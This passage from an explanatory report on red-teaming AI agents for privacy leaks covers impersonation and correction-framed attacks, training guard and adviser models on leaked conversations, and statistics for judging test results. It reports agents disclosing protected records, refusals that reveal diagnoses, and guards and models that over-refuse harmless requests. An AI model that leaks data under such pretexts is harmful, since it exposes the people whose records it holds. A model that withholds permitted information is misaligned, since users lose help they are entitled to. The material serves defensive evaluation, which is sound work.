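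The auditor raised no false alarms about explicit leaks and missed one leak in each set of 20 conversations about family history. The attacker's ability mattered more than in Zhang and Yang's first test. When the attacker worked through intermediate goals, its success rate on family history rose from 55% with an 8-billion-parameter model to 90% with a 70-billion-parameter one, so an audit with a small attacking model can miss many leaks. An attacker that plans may benefit more from a stronger model than an attacker with only basic instructions does.

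A long conversation may be a sign of an attack. The agents usually finished these tasks in two to five turns when the simulated user had no hidden aim. When the attacker with intermediate goals sought confidential meetings, it was most dangerous after 10 to 20 turns. The pool's assistant could therefore also pass unusually long conversations to a member of staff. This would inconvenience few real callers if they are as brief as the simulated ones, but it would not stop an attacker who succeeds early or starts again from another account.

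### Can a model stand in for a human attacker?

In both studies, language models played the attacker and the defender, and often the same model played both. The search might therefore find tricks that fool only models, or miss tricks a person would think of.

Two studies provide good evidence that models imitate people poorly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users, all playing customers of an airline or shop on the same 165 tasks. The customer-service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated customers were more polite, gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on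 which model played the customer, and that simulated users exposed different failures than people did.

These studies involved ordinary customers, and an attacker instructed to be persistent may be less agreeable. But if it is still too polite, simulated attacks will make a defence look stronger than it is. Groups of human attackers can also be very effective. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both human testers and an automated search attacked.

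The live Outlook trial is evidence to the contrary, as is a test with human attackers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had real email accounts and ran on Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5. One agent recognised an impostor in a shared channel but accepted the same person as its owner in a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier conversation. Another refused to disclose a Social Security number, then passed on the whole email that contained it. The agents also resisted several attacks, and the researchers were looking for failures rather than measuring how common they were. Still, the researchers and the automated search independently found that impersonation worked.

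Which model plays the other party may also matter less than the objection suggests. When Sharma and colleagues varied the receiving model in conversations without an attacker, the average share of protected details disclosed stayed between 2.3% and 2.6%. That result may not hold for attackers, since a larger attacking model made a considerable difference in Das and colleagues' test.

Impersonation succeeded repeatedly, which suggests that the model shouldn't be the one checking identity. The pool's mail software can compare the sending account with the one on file for Ilse and label the message before the assistant reads it. The software could also block any message containing her number that isn't going to an approved address, even if the assistant has believed a false story. The written instructions would then need to cover only the decisions that ordinary software can't make.

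For those decisions, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The pool's engineers could run thousands of simulated conversations overnight to choose between sets of instructions. The next day, they could ask a few colleagues who had not seen the chosen instructions to try to get Ilse's number from the agent.

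## Training a guard or adviser on conversations that leaked

Zhang and Yang used simulated leaks to write a single set of instructions for all conversations. Wen and colleagues used the same kind of leaks to train a small second model that works alongside the agent and responds to the current conversation. Their study is the most complete example so far of using red-team failures as training data.

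### Where a second model can step in

An email agent works in a loop. When a notification arrives, the agent proposes an action, such as opening a message. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the agent's context. The agent then proposes its next action, repeating the loop until it ends the task. Wen and colleagues compared defences at three points in this loop.

| Defence | When it acts | What the agent receives |
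|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | Before the first action | General advice to protect privacy |
| Guard | Before a message goes out | An error if the guard blocks the message |
| Adviser | After new information arrives | Guidance on what to share in this case |

The researchers call the adviser's method Contextualized Defense Instructing (CDI). At the swimming pool, an adviser would read a caller's email before the assistant answered it and might tell the assistant to give the lesson times but not Ilse's number.

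In the first tests, GPT-4.1 mini played all the agents in 15 scenarios, and the guards and advisers had no special training. With no defence, the agent kept 35.5% of the protected items private. Instructions raised this to 48.1%, a guard to 47.0% and an adviser to 75.9%. The guard and adviser figures are averages over five models in each role. When the requester used attacks found by search, the adviser's figure fell to 38.1% and the others fell below 20%.

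The models were better at identifying which items the agent could share than these results suggest. When the researchers asked four models directly, 97% to 99% of the answers matched the intended labels. During a conversation, however, the models often accepted the requester's reasons. The guards also treated protected details as shareable because nothing had blocked those details from reaching the agent.

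Models with extra safety training did worse in both roles. The table shows privacy preservation against ordinary requesters, with each safety model below the version it came from.

| Model | As guard | As adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.3% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 31.0% | 51.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 60.7% | 87.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 41.3% | 82.6% |

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL was trained to avoid broadly harmful content, and a polite message containing somebody's credit score doesn't look harmful in that sense. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to apply a detailed written policy, but Wen and colleagues didn't supply one, because few developers can write down in advance who may know what. gpt-oss-safeguard might do better at a clinic that has such a policy.

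### From a leak to a training exercise

The training method turns each failed conversation into a short exercise:

1. For each of the 15 scenarios, search for attacks that get past an untrained adviser.
2. Run each scenario 20 times with these attacks.
3. Cut each conversation just before the critical decision. For the guard, this is the agent's first message that shares any data. For the adviser, it is the first guidance that failed to prevent a leak, and the researchers delete that guidance.
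4. Let the model in training make the decision. The guard allows or blocks the message. The adviser writes new guidance, and the agent then takes one more action.
5. Reward the result.

The guard gets 1 point for blocking a message that leaks or allowing one that doesn't, and 0 otherwise. The adviser's reward is the appropriate disclosure score for the agent's next action, which gives credit for both sharing permitted items and protecting the others. The researchers dropped conversations in which the agent leaked something before anyone asked for it, so that the adviser would always face a request for both permitted and protected items.

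Cutting the conversation avoids simulating all of it again and makes clear which decision earned the reward. But guidance that only delays a leak until the following message would still get the full privacy score, so tests on whole conversations are necessary after training.

Wen and colleagues trained both models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same exercise, and each answer gets a reward, rᵢ. The software then calculates each answer's advantage:

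Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), explains that GRPO also limits how much one update can change an answer's probability and penalises the model for moving far from its original version. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This is a good reason to train on conversations that were about to leak, because in easy ones every answer would often get the highest reward.

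The training was small in scale. The 300 runs yielded 185 conversations for training and 30 for validation, and Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, trained for 600 steps on a single graphics processor. Finding the attacks took far more simulation, with 400 conversations per scenario and 6,000 in total.

### Old attacks, new attacks and new scenarios

For comparison, Wen and colleagues also had GPT-5 improve the fixed instructions based on failed conversations. They tested all three defences against the original attacks, then ran a new attack search against each improved defence. The table shows privacy preservation in the 15 training scenarios.

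| Defence | Before training, under attack | After training, original attacks | After training, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 11.8% | 89.0% | 55.1% |
| Guard | 14.6% | 80.2% | 50.3% |
| Adviser | 32.3% | 89.7% | 79.5% |

The improved instructions looked as good as the trained adviser against the original attacks, but fell 24 points behind it against the new ones. The instructions had become largely a list of prohibitions based on attacks that GPT-5 had seen, and small changes to a request were enough to get past the guard. Among the untrained advisers, gpt-oss-20B did best under attack, with 50.0%. It is about five times as large as the trained adviser, so size did not make up for the missing training.

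The researchers then tried the defences on 100 scenarios that they had not used for training.

| Defence | Privacy preservation | Helpfulness | Appropriate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 80.7% | 66.3% |
| Untrained adviser | 70.0% | 81.6% | 77.1% |
| Improved instructions | 85.1% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| Trained guard | 83.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% |
| Trained adviser | 94.2% | 80.6% | 86.5% |

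The adviser's 94.2% is impressive, but the requesters in these scenarios were evidently ordinary. An undefended agent kept 36.8% of the protected items private here, close to its 35.5% against ordinary requesters in the training scenarios and far above its 8.8% under attack. The results therefore show that the adviser can handle new situations, and new attacks in familiar situations, but not how it would handle a new attack in a new situation. A determined stranger would bring that combination to the pool's assistant.

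A capable agent may not need an adviser for ordinary requests. With Qwen3-32B as the agent, the trained adviser scored 89.9% for privacy, against 75.0% for the improved instructions. With the stronger GPT-4.1, the instructions did slightly better on all three measures, including privacy, where they scored 96.2% against the adviser's 95.2%. The instructions describe a complicated checking procedure, which a strong agent can carry out on its own. The adviser does that reasoning for a weaker agent and gives it a simple order.

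### A request for four items

One of the paper's examples shows why the guard made the agent less helpful. Emily Carter, a small-business owner, is a client of John Miller, a credit analyst, and will speak at a workshop that Sarah Thompson is organising. John's agent is allowed to tell Sarah about the workshop arrangements, but not about Emily's finances or home address. In one message, Sarah's agent asks for the time of Emily's question-and-answer session, the title of her talk, her credit score and her "masked" home address, although the address on file is complete.

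Before training, the adviser identified the credit score and address as sensitive but still advised the agent to confirm everything, on the grounds that the workshop might require the score and that a masked address was safe. After training, it reassessed the relationship between John and Sarah and advised the agent to confirm only the workshop details and decline to confirm the score or address.

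The untrained guard accepted the same excuses. The trained guard blocked the message, although it was still unsure about the address. Recognising one protected item was enough to earn its reward, so training gave it little incentive to learn about the others. After the block, the agent received an error that mentioned privacy but didn't identify the problem. In such cases the agent often kept sending new versions, which the guard also blocked, until the agent gave up and shared nothing. On the 100 unseen scenarios, training reduced the guarded agent's helpfulness from 79.3% to 69.0%.

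A guard that edits messages could avoid this loop, but it also has to know what the task requires. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested a separate model that removed sensitive details from agents' messages. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of tasks with a useful result fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the filter also deleted items that the recipient needed. A guard that names the protected item when it blocks a message might work better, and it would be more like an adviser.

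### Rewarding privacy alone

Wen and colleagues also trained the adviser with different rewards. The table shows the results on the unseen scenarios.

| Reward for the adviser | Privacy preservation | Helpfulness | Appropriate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70.0% | 81.6% | 77.1% |
| Privacy preservation only | 97.4% | 48.0% | 63.8% |
| Appropriate disclosure only | 45.0% | 87.4% | 72.3% |
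| Privacy for 400 steps, then appropriate disclosure for 200 | 94.2% | 80.6% | 86.5% |

An adviser trained only for privacy protected nearly all the private information but also withheld more than half of what the recipient was entitled to know. It scored lower on appropriate disclosure than an agent with no defence. In Emily's case, it told the agent not to share even the time of her session without explicit authorisation.

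Rewarding appropriate disclosure from the start caused the opposite problem, and the adviser became less protective than it had been before training. The researchers think this reward was too noisy a signal early in training. The way the reward is calculated may be another reason. Suppose one piece of guidance about Emily leads the agent to share only the two permitted items, a second leads it to share all four items, and a third leads it to share nothing.

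| What the agent shares | Privacy reward | Advantage | Appropriate disclosure reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two permitted items | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.07 |
| All four items | 0 | −1.41 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −1.34 |

Under the privacy reward, sharing nothing earns as much as the correct answer, so training encourages both equally. Under the appropriate-disclosure reward, sharing everything still earns 0.67, so training can push the adviser towards sharing everything if it rarely finds the correct answer at first. Training with the privacy reward first makes indiscriminate sharing rare, and the second stage restores the helpful answers.

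Many earlier simulations label only what an agent must withhold, so a developer who trains on their records can reward only privacy and can't see any loss of helpfulness in the scores. Adding the missing labels need not take much work. Wen and colleagues took existing scenarios that contained only protected items, had GPT-5 invent items that the recipient could properly have, and checked each scenario by hand. The pool's engineers could similarly add a permitted lesson time to every record in which a stranger asks for Ilse's number.

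Helpfulness didn't collapse when the researchers trained the adviser on only five scenarios using the privacy reward alone. Privacy preservation was 91.7% and helpfulness was 75.1%. They suggest that training on fewer scenarios is easier because the adviser can more readily discover the common attack strategies. Training on 15 scenarios gave slightly better final results, but only with the two-stage reward.

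### Training the agent's own judgement

An adviser adds a model call whenever new information arrives. Other researchers have trained the agent's own model to decide what to share. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used 590 invented tasks, each with items that the task required and items that the model had to withhold. In their method, CI-RL, the model first reasons about whether each item is appropriate to share, then writes its answer. A program searches the answer for keywords and calculates

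reward = share of required items present − share of restricted items present.

An answer in the wrong format scores −1. Sharing all four of Emily's items and sharing none would both score 0, so neither extreme has an advantage.

The training raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that contained no restricted item from 46.9% to 75.0% on test tasks of the same kind. The share that also included everything required rose from 29.7% to 48.4%, so more than half still contained a restricted item or left out something required. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that on PrivacyLens, a separate test of agents that use tools, the same model's leakage fell from 50.3% to 33.7% and its helpfulness rose slightly, from 1.99 to 2.08 out of 3. For Llama 3.1 8B, leakage was 18.2% before training and 18.5% after.

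Some rewards are stricter about leaks. *PrivAct* trains several cooperating agents on preference pairs and rewards helpfulness only if nothing leaks. Any leak makes the reward negative, and the more helpful the leaking reply, the lower its reward. This reduced leakage by up to 12.32% at similar helpfulness. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) applies a reward when a model rewrites a user's request for another model. It gives −1 for any leak and otherwise rewards the model for keeping what the task needs. Both rules would rank sharing nothing about Emily above sharing everything, which appropriate disclosure does not.

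A single score for a whole answer doesn't show the model which item was wrong. *It Takes Two* (Park, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed feedback. The model first writes reasons for sharing each permitted item and for withholding each protected one. One copy of the model then receives the reasons for sharing, and another receives those for withholding. Training moves the model's word probabilities towards those of both copies. With Qwen3-4B, the share of completely correct answers rose from 26.0% to 57.3%, while CI-RL reached only 26.9%. Training towards the withholding copy alone protected more information but made the model less useful, much as the privacy reward did to the adviser.

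They also tested the model on CIMemories, in which a fact about a user can be appropriate to share in one task but not in another. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had inappropriately shared about 26% of the facts at least once, the CI-RL model about 21%, and the new model less than 5%. This is some of the best evidence that training can teach a model to consider the setting as well as the type of information. It would be stronger if the comparison also showed how often each model shared those facts when it should.

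### Rewards based on people's judgements

In most of these studies, language models also decided what counts as private. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) instead used 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who compared pairs of agents' messages, marked leaks and missing information, and explained their choices. Two annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a message leaked private information, which suggests that some cases have no single right answer.

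The researchers used these annotations to train one reward model on people's preferences and leak labels, leaving out the labels for missing information because they were too rare. They also tried an untrained judge that read people's full comments on two earlier replies to the same task before comparing new ones. The table shows the results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model, with GPT-5.5 for comparison.

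| Model and reward | Leaks something | Omits something needed | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, no privacy training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron, CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Nemotron, trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Nemotron, judge with people's comments | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5, no extra training | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

The reward model that was not trained on omissions produced an agent that leaked less but omitted more, which is consistent with the adviser's results. The judge with people's comments reduced leaks almost as much without increasing omissions. Tamber and colleagues also penalized very short replies, because an agent could otherwise avoid leaks by writing almost nothing. GPT-5.5 did much better than any of the small trained models, so a developer who can choose a stronger agent should do that before training a weak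 one.

### Facts that leak without being named

All these rewards depend on recognising a protected item in the agent's messages. *Indistinguishable Agents* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can pass such a judge's check and still reveal the fact. In one example, a shopping agent acts for a retired man whose pension fund has collapsed. The agent tells the shop's assistant that the customer has financial difficulties, without mentioning the pension.

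To catch this, they run each task in two versions that differ only in the user's private details. In the other version, the pension fund becomes a small side business. Another model sees everything the shop sees and estimates which version is real:

ℓ = log P(what the shop sees | real details) − log P(what the shop sees | substitute details)

The agent's reward is its success at the task minus a penalty that grows with ℓ, up to a limit. If the agent behaves identically in both versions, ℓ is zero and the shop learns nothing about the difference.

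In the harder shopping test, a separate model identified the real version about 90% of the time when the agent had no defence. After the training, this fell to about 52%, barely better than guessing, and the agent's task success rose from 58.6% to 83.8%. Training with a reward that penalised only recognisable mentions of private details left the separate model's accuracy at about 75%. Removing private details before the agent saw them protected privacy equally well, but task success fell to 35.2%.

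He and colleagues list Wen's method among those that rely on a judge of disclosures, but they did not test the adviser. Their test is easier in one respect, because the private details are never relevant to the purchase. At the pool, by contrast, Ilse's asthma should affect what the assistant tells the instructor but not what it tells a caller. The shop's assistant also asked a scripted question, whereas a human attacker could follow up on a vague answer.

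In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train agents with a reward that also depends on what an outsider can infer. A second model reads the agent's reply and tries to reconstruct the private facts, such as a tenant's maximum rent. The reward is the agent's progress on the task minus half the leakage, with the most serious items counting three times as much as the least serious. In single exchanges, this reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in models with 8 billion parameters. The second model stayed the same throughout training, so the agents could have learned to hide facts from that model specifically.

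## What passing a red-team test shows

Suppose the swimming pool's engineers run every prompt in their collection against the repaired assistant, and it leaks no private information. How much they can conclude from this depends on where the prompts came from, how many there were, and how closely they resemble what callers will ask.

### Old prompts, held-out prompts and new attacks

Rerunning old prompts gives the weakest evidence, because the assistant may have learned to refuse only those. A published corpus also loses its value as a test once later models train on it, and outsiders rarely know whether they have. Testers can check for this by rewriting the prompts with new names, details and wording. A much worse score on the rewritten prompts suggests that the model had learned the originals.

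Engineers can test a model better by holding out part of the corpus, keeping it out of training and using it only for testing. But if they split the corpus at random, both parts will contain variations on the same tricks. A stricter test uses prompts from attackers whose work was not used in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Even this set favours the new model in comparisons with older GPT models, because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat those older models.

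Testers develop an adaptive attack against the specific defence they are testing. Such an attack often succeeds where old prompts fail, as it did against Wen and colleagues' improved instructions. New prompts can also get past a filter without being adapted to it, as PrivAgent's did with PromptGuard.

OpenAI also tested Astra with attackers that read its answers and change their approach over several turns. The model passes only if it withstands every allowed attempt, which is much harder than doing well on average. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in material it was reading. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with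 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Withstanding an adaptive attack is stronger evidence than passing a test with fixed prompts, but only for attackers with similar skill and a similar number of attempts. Adaptive testing also makes models harder to compare, because each one faces different attacks. Fixed prompts are still useful for comparing models and for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old leak.

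### No leaks in 630 tests

If an assistant's true leak rate is p, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the leak rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 630 tests, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 3/630, or 0.48%. The test therefore can't rule out about 4,800 leaks in a million similar requests, though the true number could be zero.

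| Independent tests, all without a leak | Upper limit on the leak rate | Leaks this allows in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3.3% | 33,000 |
| 630 | 0.48% | 4,800 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the judge catches every leak. If it catches only 90%, the limit for 630 tests rises to about 0.53%.

It also assumes that the tests are independent, but red-team prompts are often variations on a few ideas. Suppose the 630 prompts describe 90 situations, each worded in seven ways. If the assistant always treats the seven wordings alike, the engineers have really run only 90 tests, and the limit is 3.3%. Statisticians describe cases in between with the design effect:

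D = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per situation, and ρ measures how strongly the results within a situation agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. Dividing the number of tests by D gives the equivalent number of independent tests. With m = 7 and ρ = 0.5, D is 4, so 630 tests are equivalent to about 158 independent ones and the limit is 1.9%. If nothing leaks, all the results are the same and the engineers can't estimate ρ from them. They need earlier tests that did produce leaks, or they can cautiously count each situation as a single test.

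A passing result applies only to requests like those tested, and more tests of the same kind can't fix this. People may ask for other things, and an attacker will look for whatever the engineers left out.

### A Swiss model under different kinds of request

In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) measured how much the kind of request matters. The main target was Apertus v1.5, an open Swiss model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Public administrations and hospitals are interested in such models because they can run them themselves.

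The tests used 60 invented people with diagnoses and deliberately invalid social security numbers. In each scenario, the model was deployed at a hospital, an employer, a tax office, a health insurer or a town's social services. Its system prompt contained three people's records and a rule to give each person's data only to that person. The rule was in one of three languages and the user's request in one of six, which made 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 scenarios.

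Each scenario had seven requests, for a total of 630 tests. One request asked directly for another person's data, three presented the request as correcting an error, and three asked for records in another form, such as a summary. Otroshi Shahreza then repeated the tests with a stricter rule, under which the model must never confirm, correct or complete details about other people. The table shows leak rates for five of the 12 models, with their optional reasoning mode off.

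| Model | Direct request | Correction | Correction, stricter rule | Records in another form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 26% | 96% | 93% | 61% |
| Apertus 70B | 4% | 95% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 66% | 21% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3 32B leaked nothing in 90 direct requests but leaked in two-thirds of the corrections. Leakage also varied by language, with Llama 3.3 70B leaking in none of the 45 corrections written in German but in 24% of those in Italian. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* that prompts in other languages can also extract personal information memorised from English text.

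Even Gemma's row of zeros doesn't mean it kept everything private. When users asked whether another person was older than them, it answered correctly 96% of the time. A judge searching for birth dates would find none in those one-word replies.

A refusal can also reveal private information. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to say whether someone had a mental-health diagnosis for 75% of the people who had one, but for only 25% of those who did not. For most of the others, it said that the person had no diagnosis. A test that counted refusals as passes would reward this behaviour. Running each test in two versions, as He and colleagues did, would expose it.

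Some failures were harder to see because the leaks were in the model's reasoning. Olmo 3.1 32B Think almost never leaked protected information in its final answers, but half of its replies contained some when the reasoning was included.

Otroshi Shahreza tested identity checks by allowing registered representatives to receive another person's data. Their requests serve as harmless counterparts to those of impostors, who claim to be representatives while logged in as somebody else. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B gave the data to every representative and no impostors. Qwen3 8B gave it to 96% of the representatives and 91% of the impostors.

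The study also tested Apertus at several stages of its training. In the 70B version, the last stage cut the leak rate for direct requests from 32% to 4%, but the rate for corrections hardly changed, going from 96% to 95%. A developer who tested only direct requests would have thought training had largely solved the problem.

The privacy tests were close to independent, with a design effect of about 1, partly because each request used a new set of people. In a separate test of stereotypes, 896 pairs of questions came from 17 items and provided about as much information as 60 independent pairs.

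The system prompt was the only defence, with no filter on replies and no software restricting which records the model could read, so these figures do not measure how often a finished service would leak. A hospital could prevent all of these leaks by loading only the logged-in patient's record.

### Passing by refusing too much

Most benchmarks for over-refusal use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Another benchmark, OR-Bench, covers ten sensitive categories. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses both benchmarks and measures over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, directly or indirectly.

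The leading models now do well on the older benchmarks. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on ten public collections and found that the classic over-refusal tests are nearly saturated, so they hardly distinguish between these models. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. OpenAI says that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones.

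Apertus is an exception. According to its developers' figures, which Otroshi Shahreza cites, the 8B version refused 3.6% of harmless prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench early in its post-training and 81.5% at the end. The finished model also leaked in 96% of the correction tests. It had become very cautious about requests that sounded dangerous, but it still disclosed patients' records when asked politely.

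General benchmarks provide little evidence about how a model handles privacy, and those that cover it often have few privacy examples. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses 300 requests on ten topics, one of which is privacy. Only ten of its privacy requests are meant to be harmless. Even if a model answered all ten, its true over-refusal rate for such requests could be as high as 26%.

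Language models can write additional harmless examples. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which covers safety, security and privacy, generates harmless questions that use sensitive terms and sound like those of real users. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) makes examples that more closely resemble requests a model should refuse. It takes such a request, for example one for someone's private contact details, and changes what it asks for but keeps the form of the sentence. A model can pass this test by recognising private types of information, without using any information about who is asking.

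A test should also check that the model could have disclosed the information. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited how often four commercial chatbots withheld personal details from earlier conversations. On average, they withheld about 69% in two settings that kept some form of memory and 85.8% in a third that kept none. The paper warns against interpreting the higher rate as more refusals, since a chatbot can't disclose what it no longer has. Otroshi Shahreza avoided this problem by also having users ask for their own records, which the models reproduced 85% to 100% of the time.

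*FORGETMENOT* also distinguishes withholding a detail from refusing to help. ChatGPT had the highest share of safe responses, at 47.4%, followed by Claude at 44.4%, while Replika's share was 16.6%. Gemini cited a privacy or safety policy most often, in 27.5% of cases. The chatbots refused far more often when the detail was an identifier (31.3%) than when it was a preference (4.8%). A benchmark of only phone numbers and similar identifiers would therefore make them look more careful than they are.

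### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, question whether companies and governments should trust red teaming as much as they do. They warn that relying on it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", or measures that reassure people without making them much safer. A US executive order then in force mentioned red teaming eight times but did not specify which risks testers should look for, who should take part or how to report the results.

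Feffer and colleagues examined six red-team exercises, most of them by AI companies, and surveyed the research. The aims were often as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour. Some testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful replies were easy to get, so risks that were harder to trigger may have gone untested. There was no standard for what to publish, and specific examples of failures were public in only half the cases.

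A broad red-team exercise can neglect risks such as privacy leaks. Only a small share of the attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers sought personal information. A company could truthfully say that people had attacked its model tens of thousands of times and still know little about whether the model gives out addresses.

Red teaming finds faults that developers can fix, such as the weakness to impersonation that Zhang and Yang's search exposed. Even a vague exercise produces solid evidence when it finds a leak, because one leak proves that the system can fail. Some secrecy is also justified, since publishing every successful prompt would help attackers and make the prompts less useful as a test.

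This argument supports red teaming as a way to find faults, which Feffer and colleagues accept. They think companies may use it effectively when they do it privately. But the argument doesn't justify a company saying only that it has red-teamed its model. The need for secrecy also doesn't justify withholding the number of tests, the kinds of attack or the leak rate, because none of these gives an attacker a working prompt.

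Feffer and colleagues propose questions that would make such statements more useful. Before the exercise, the organisers should specify the version of the model, the risk they are testing and what counts as success. Afterwards, they should report the resources they used, what they found and how they will check the fixes. The pool's engineers could answer all of these questions on one page.

### What developers disclose

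Businesses that buy access to a model usually depend on its system card, the developer's report on its safety tests. These reports contain less about requests for personal information than a buyer might expect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included two personal-data categories in its standard test of disallowed content. GPT-5's reasoning model scored slightly below its predecessor in one and slightly above it in the other, and OpenAI attributed both differences to chance. OpenAI also considered the test nearly saturated and planned to stop publishing it.

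The main table of content-safety results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has eight categories, such as extremism, self-harm and gore, but none for personal data. Dropping a personal-data test that every model passes is reasonable, but those tests didn't cover everything. Without a harder replacement, a buyer can't tell whether protection has improved.

The Astra system card reports OpenAI's test of whether agents leaked data while working in realistic email, messaging and sales applications. The table shows how often they did, with and without a policy telling the agent when to ask the user for approval.

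| Data exfiltration | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| With the confirmation policy, the default for users | 8.8% | 4.5% |

Astra leaked much less than the older model. The policy didn't reduce Astra's leaks further, although it did reduce GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so the leak rates don't represent ordinary use. The table doesn't separate personal information from other data. It also omits the number of runs, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty. Astra's fixed jailbreak test covers biological, violent and cybersecurity risks rather than privacy.

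After Astra did not try to get around certain restrictions in OpenAI's tests, OpenAI wrote that this did not establish that the model would respect every restriction in other settings.

Another OpenAI method could answer a buyer's question more directly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 8.6 per 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. A similar figure for personal information would show roughly how often ordinary users receive details they shouldn't. Buyers would learn little from it about determined attackers, who are rare in a random sample.

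Other developers' figures measure different things. Anthropic's low reported over-refusal rate for Opus 5 covers harmless requests in general. Google's published memorisation test for VaultGemma measured copied training text, not what a chatbot discloses from a web page or a customer's file.

### What a European regulator expects

In the European Union, extraction tests can also affect a model's legal status. Data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a developer may want to show that its model contains no personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, says in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case (EDPB, 2024).

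A model counts as anonymous only if it is insignificantly likely that anyone could extract personal data about people in its training data directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Both conditions apply to every data subject, so a low average leak rate is not enough. A model that protected everyone except the choir's treasurer would do very well in a large test, but it wouldn't be anonymous.

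The board lists several attacks that developers could test, including getting the model to repeat training text, reconstructing training data, and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Authorities should consider the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of the tests, and may expect more of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

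Refusal training and output filters can't meet this standard on their own if outsiders have direct access to the model. The EDPB notes that measures applied to outputs may not reduce the risk of direct extraction, and Hu and colleagues' audit illustrates this problem. Developers have a stronger case if they also removed personal data before training or used differential privacy, both of which the EDPB tells authorities to examine.

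The developer also has to document its case, ideally with records of who tested the model, when, how and to what extent, and what the results were. If an authority can't confirm from these records that the measures were effective, it can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The opinion's test for anonymity concerns people whose data went into training. A model that passed this test could still give a caller Ilse's number, because the assistant reads the number from the lesson list.
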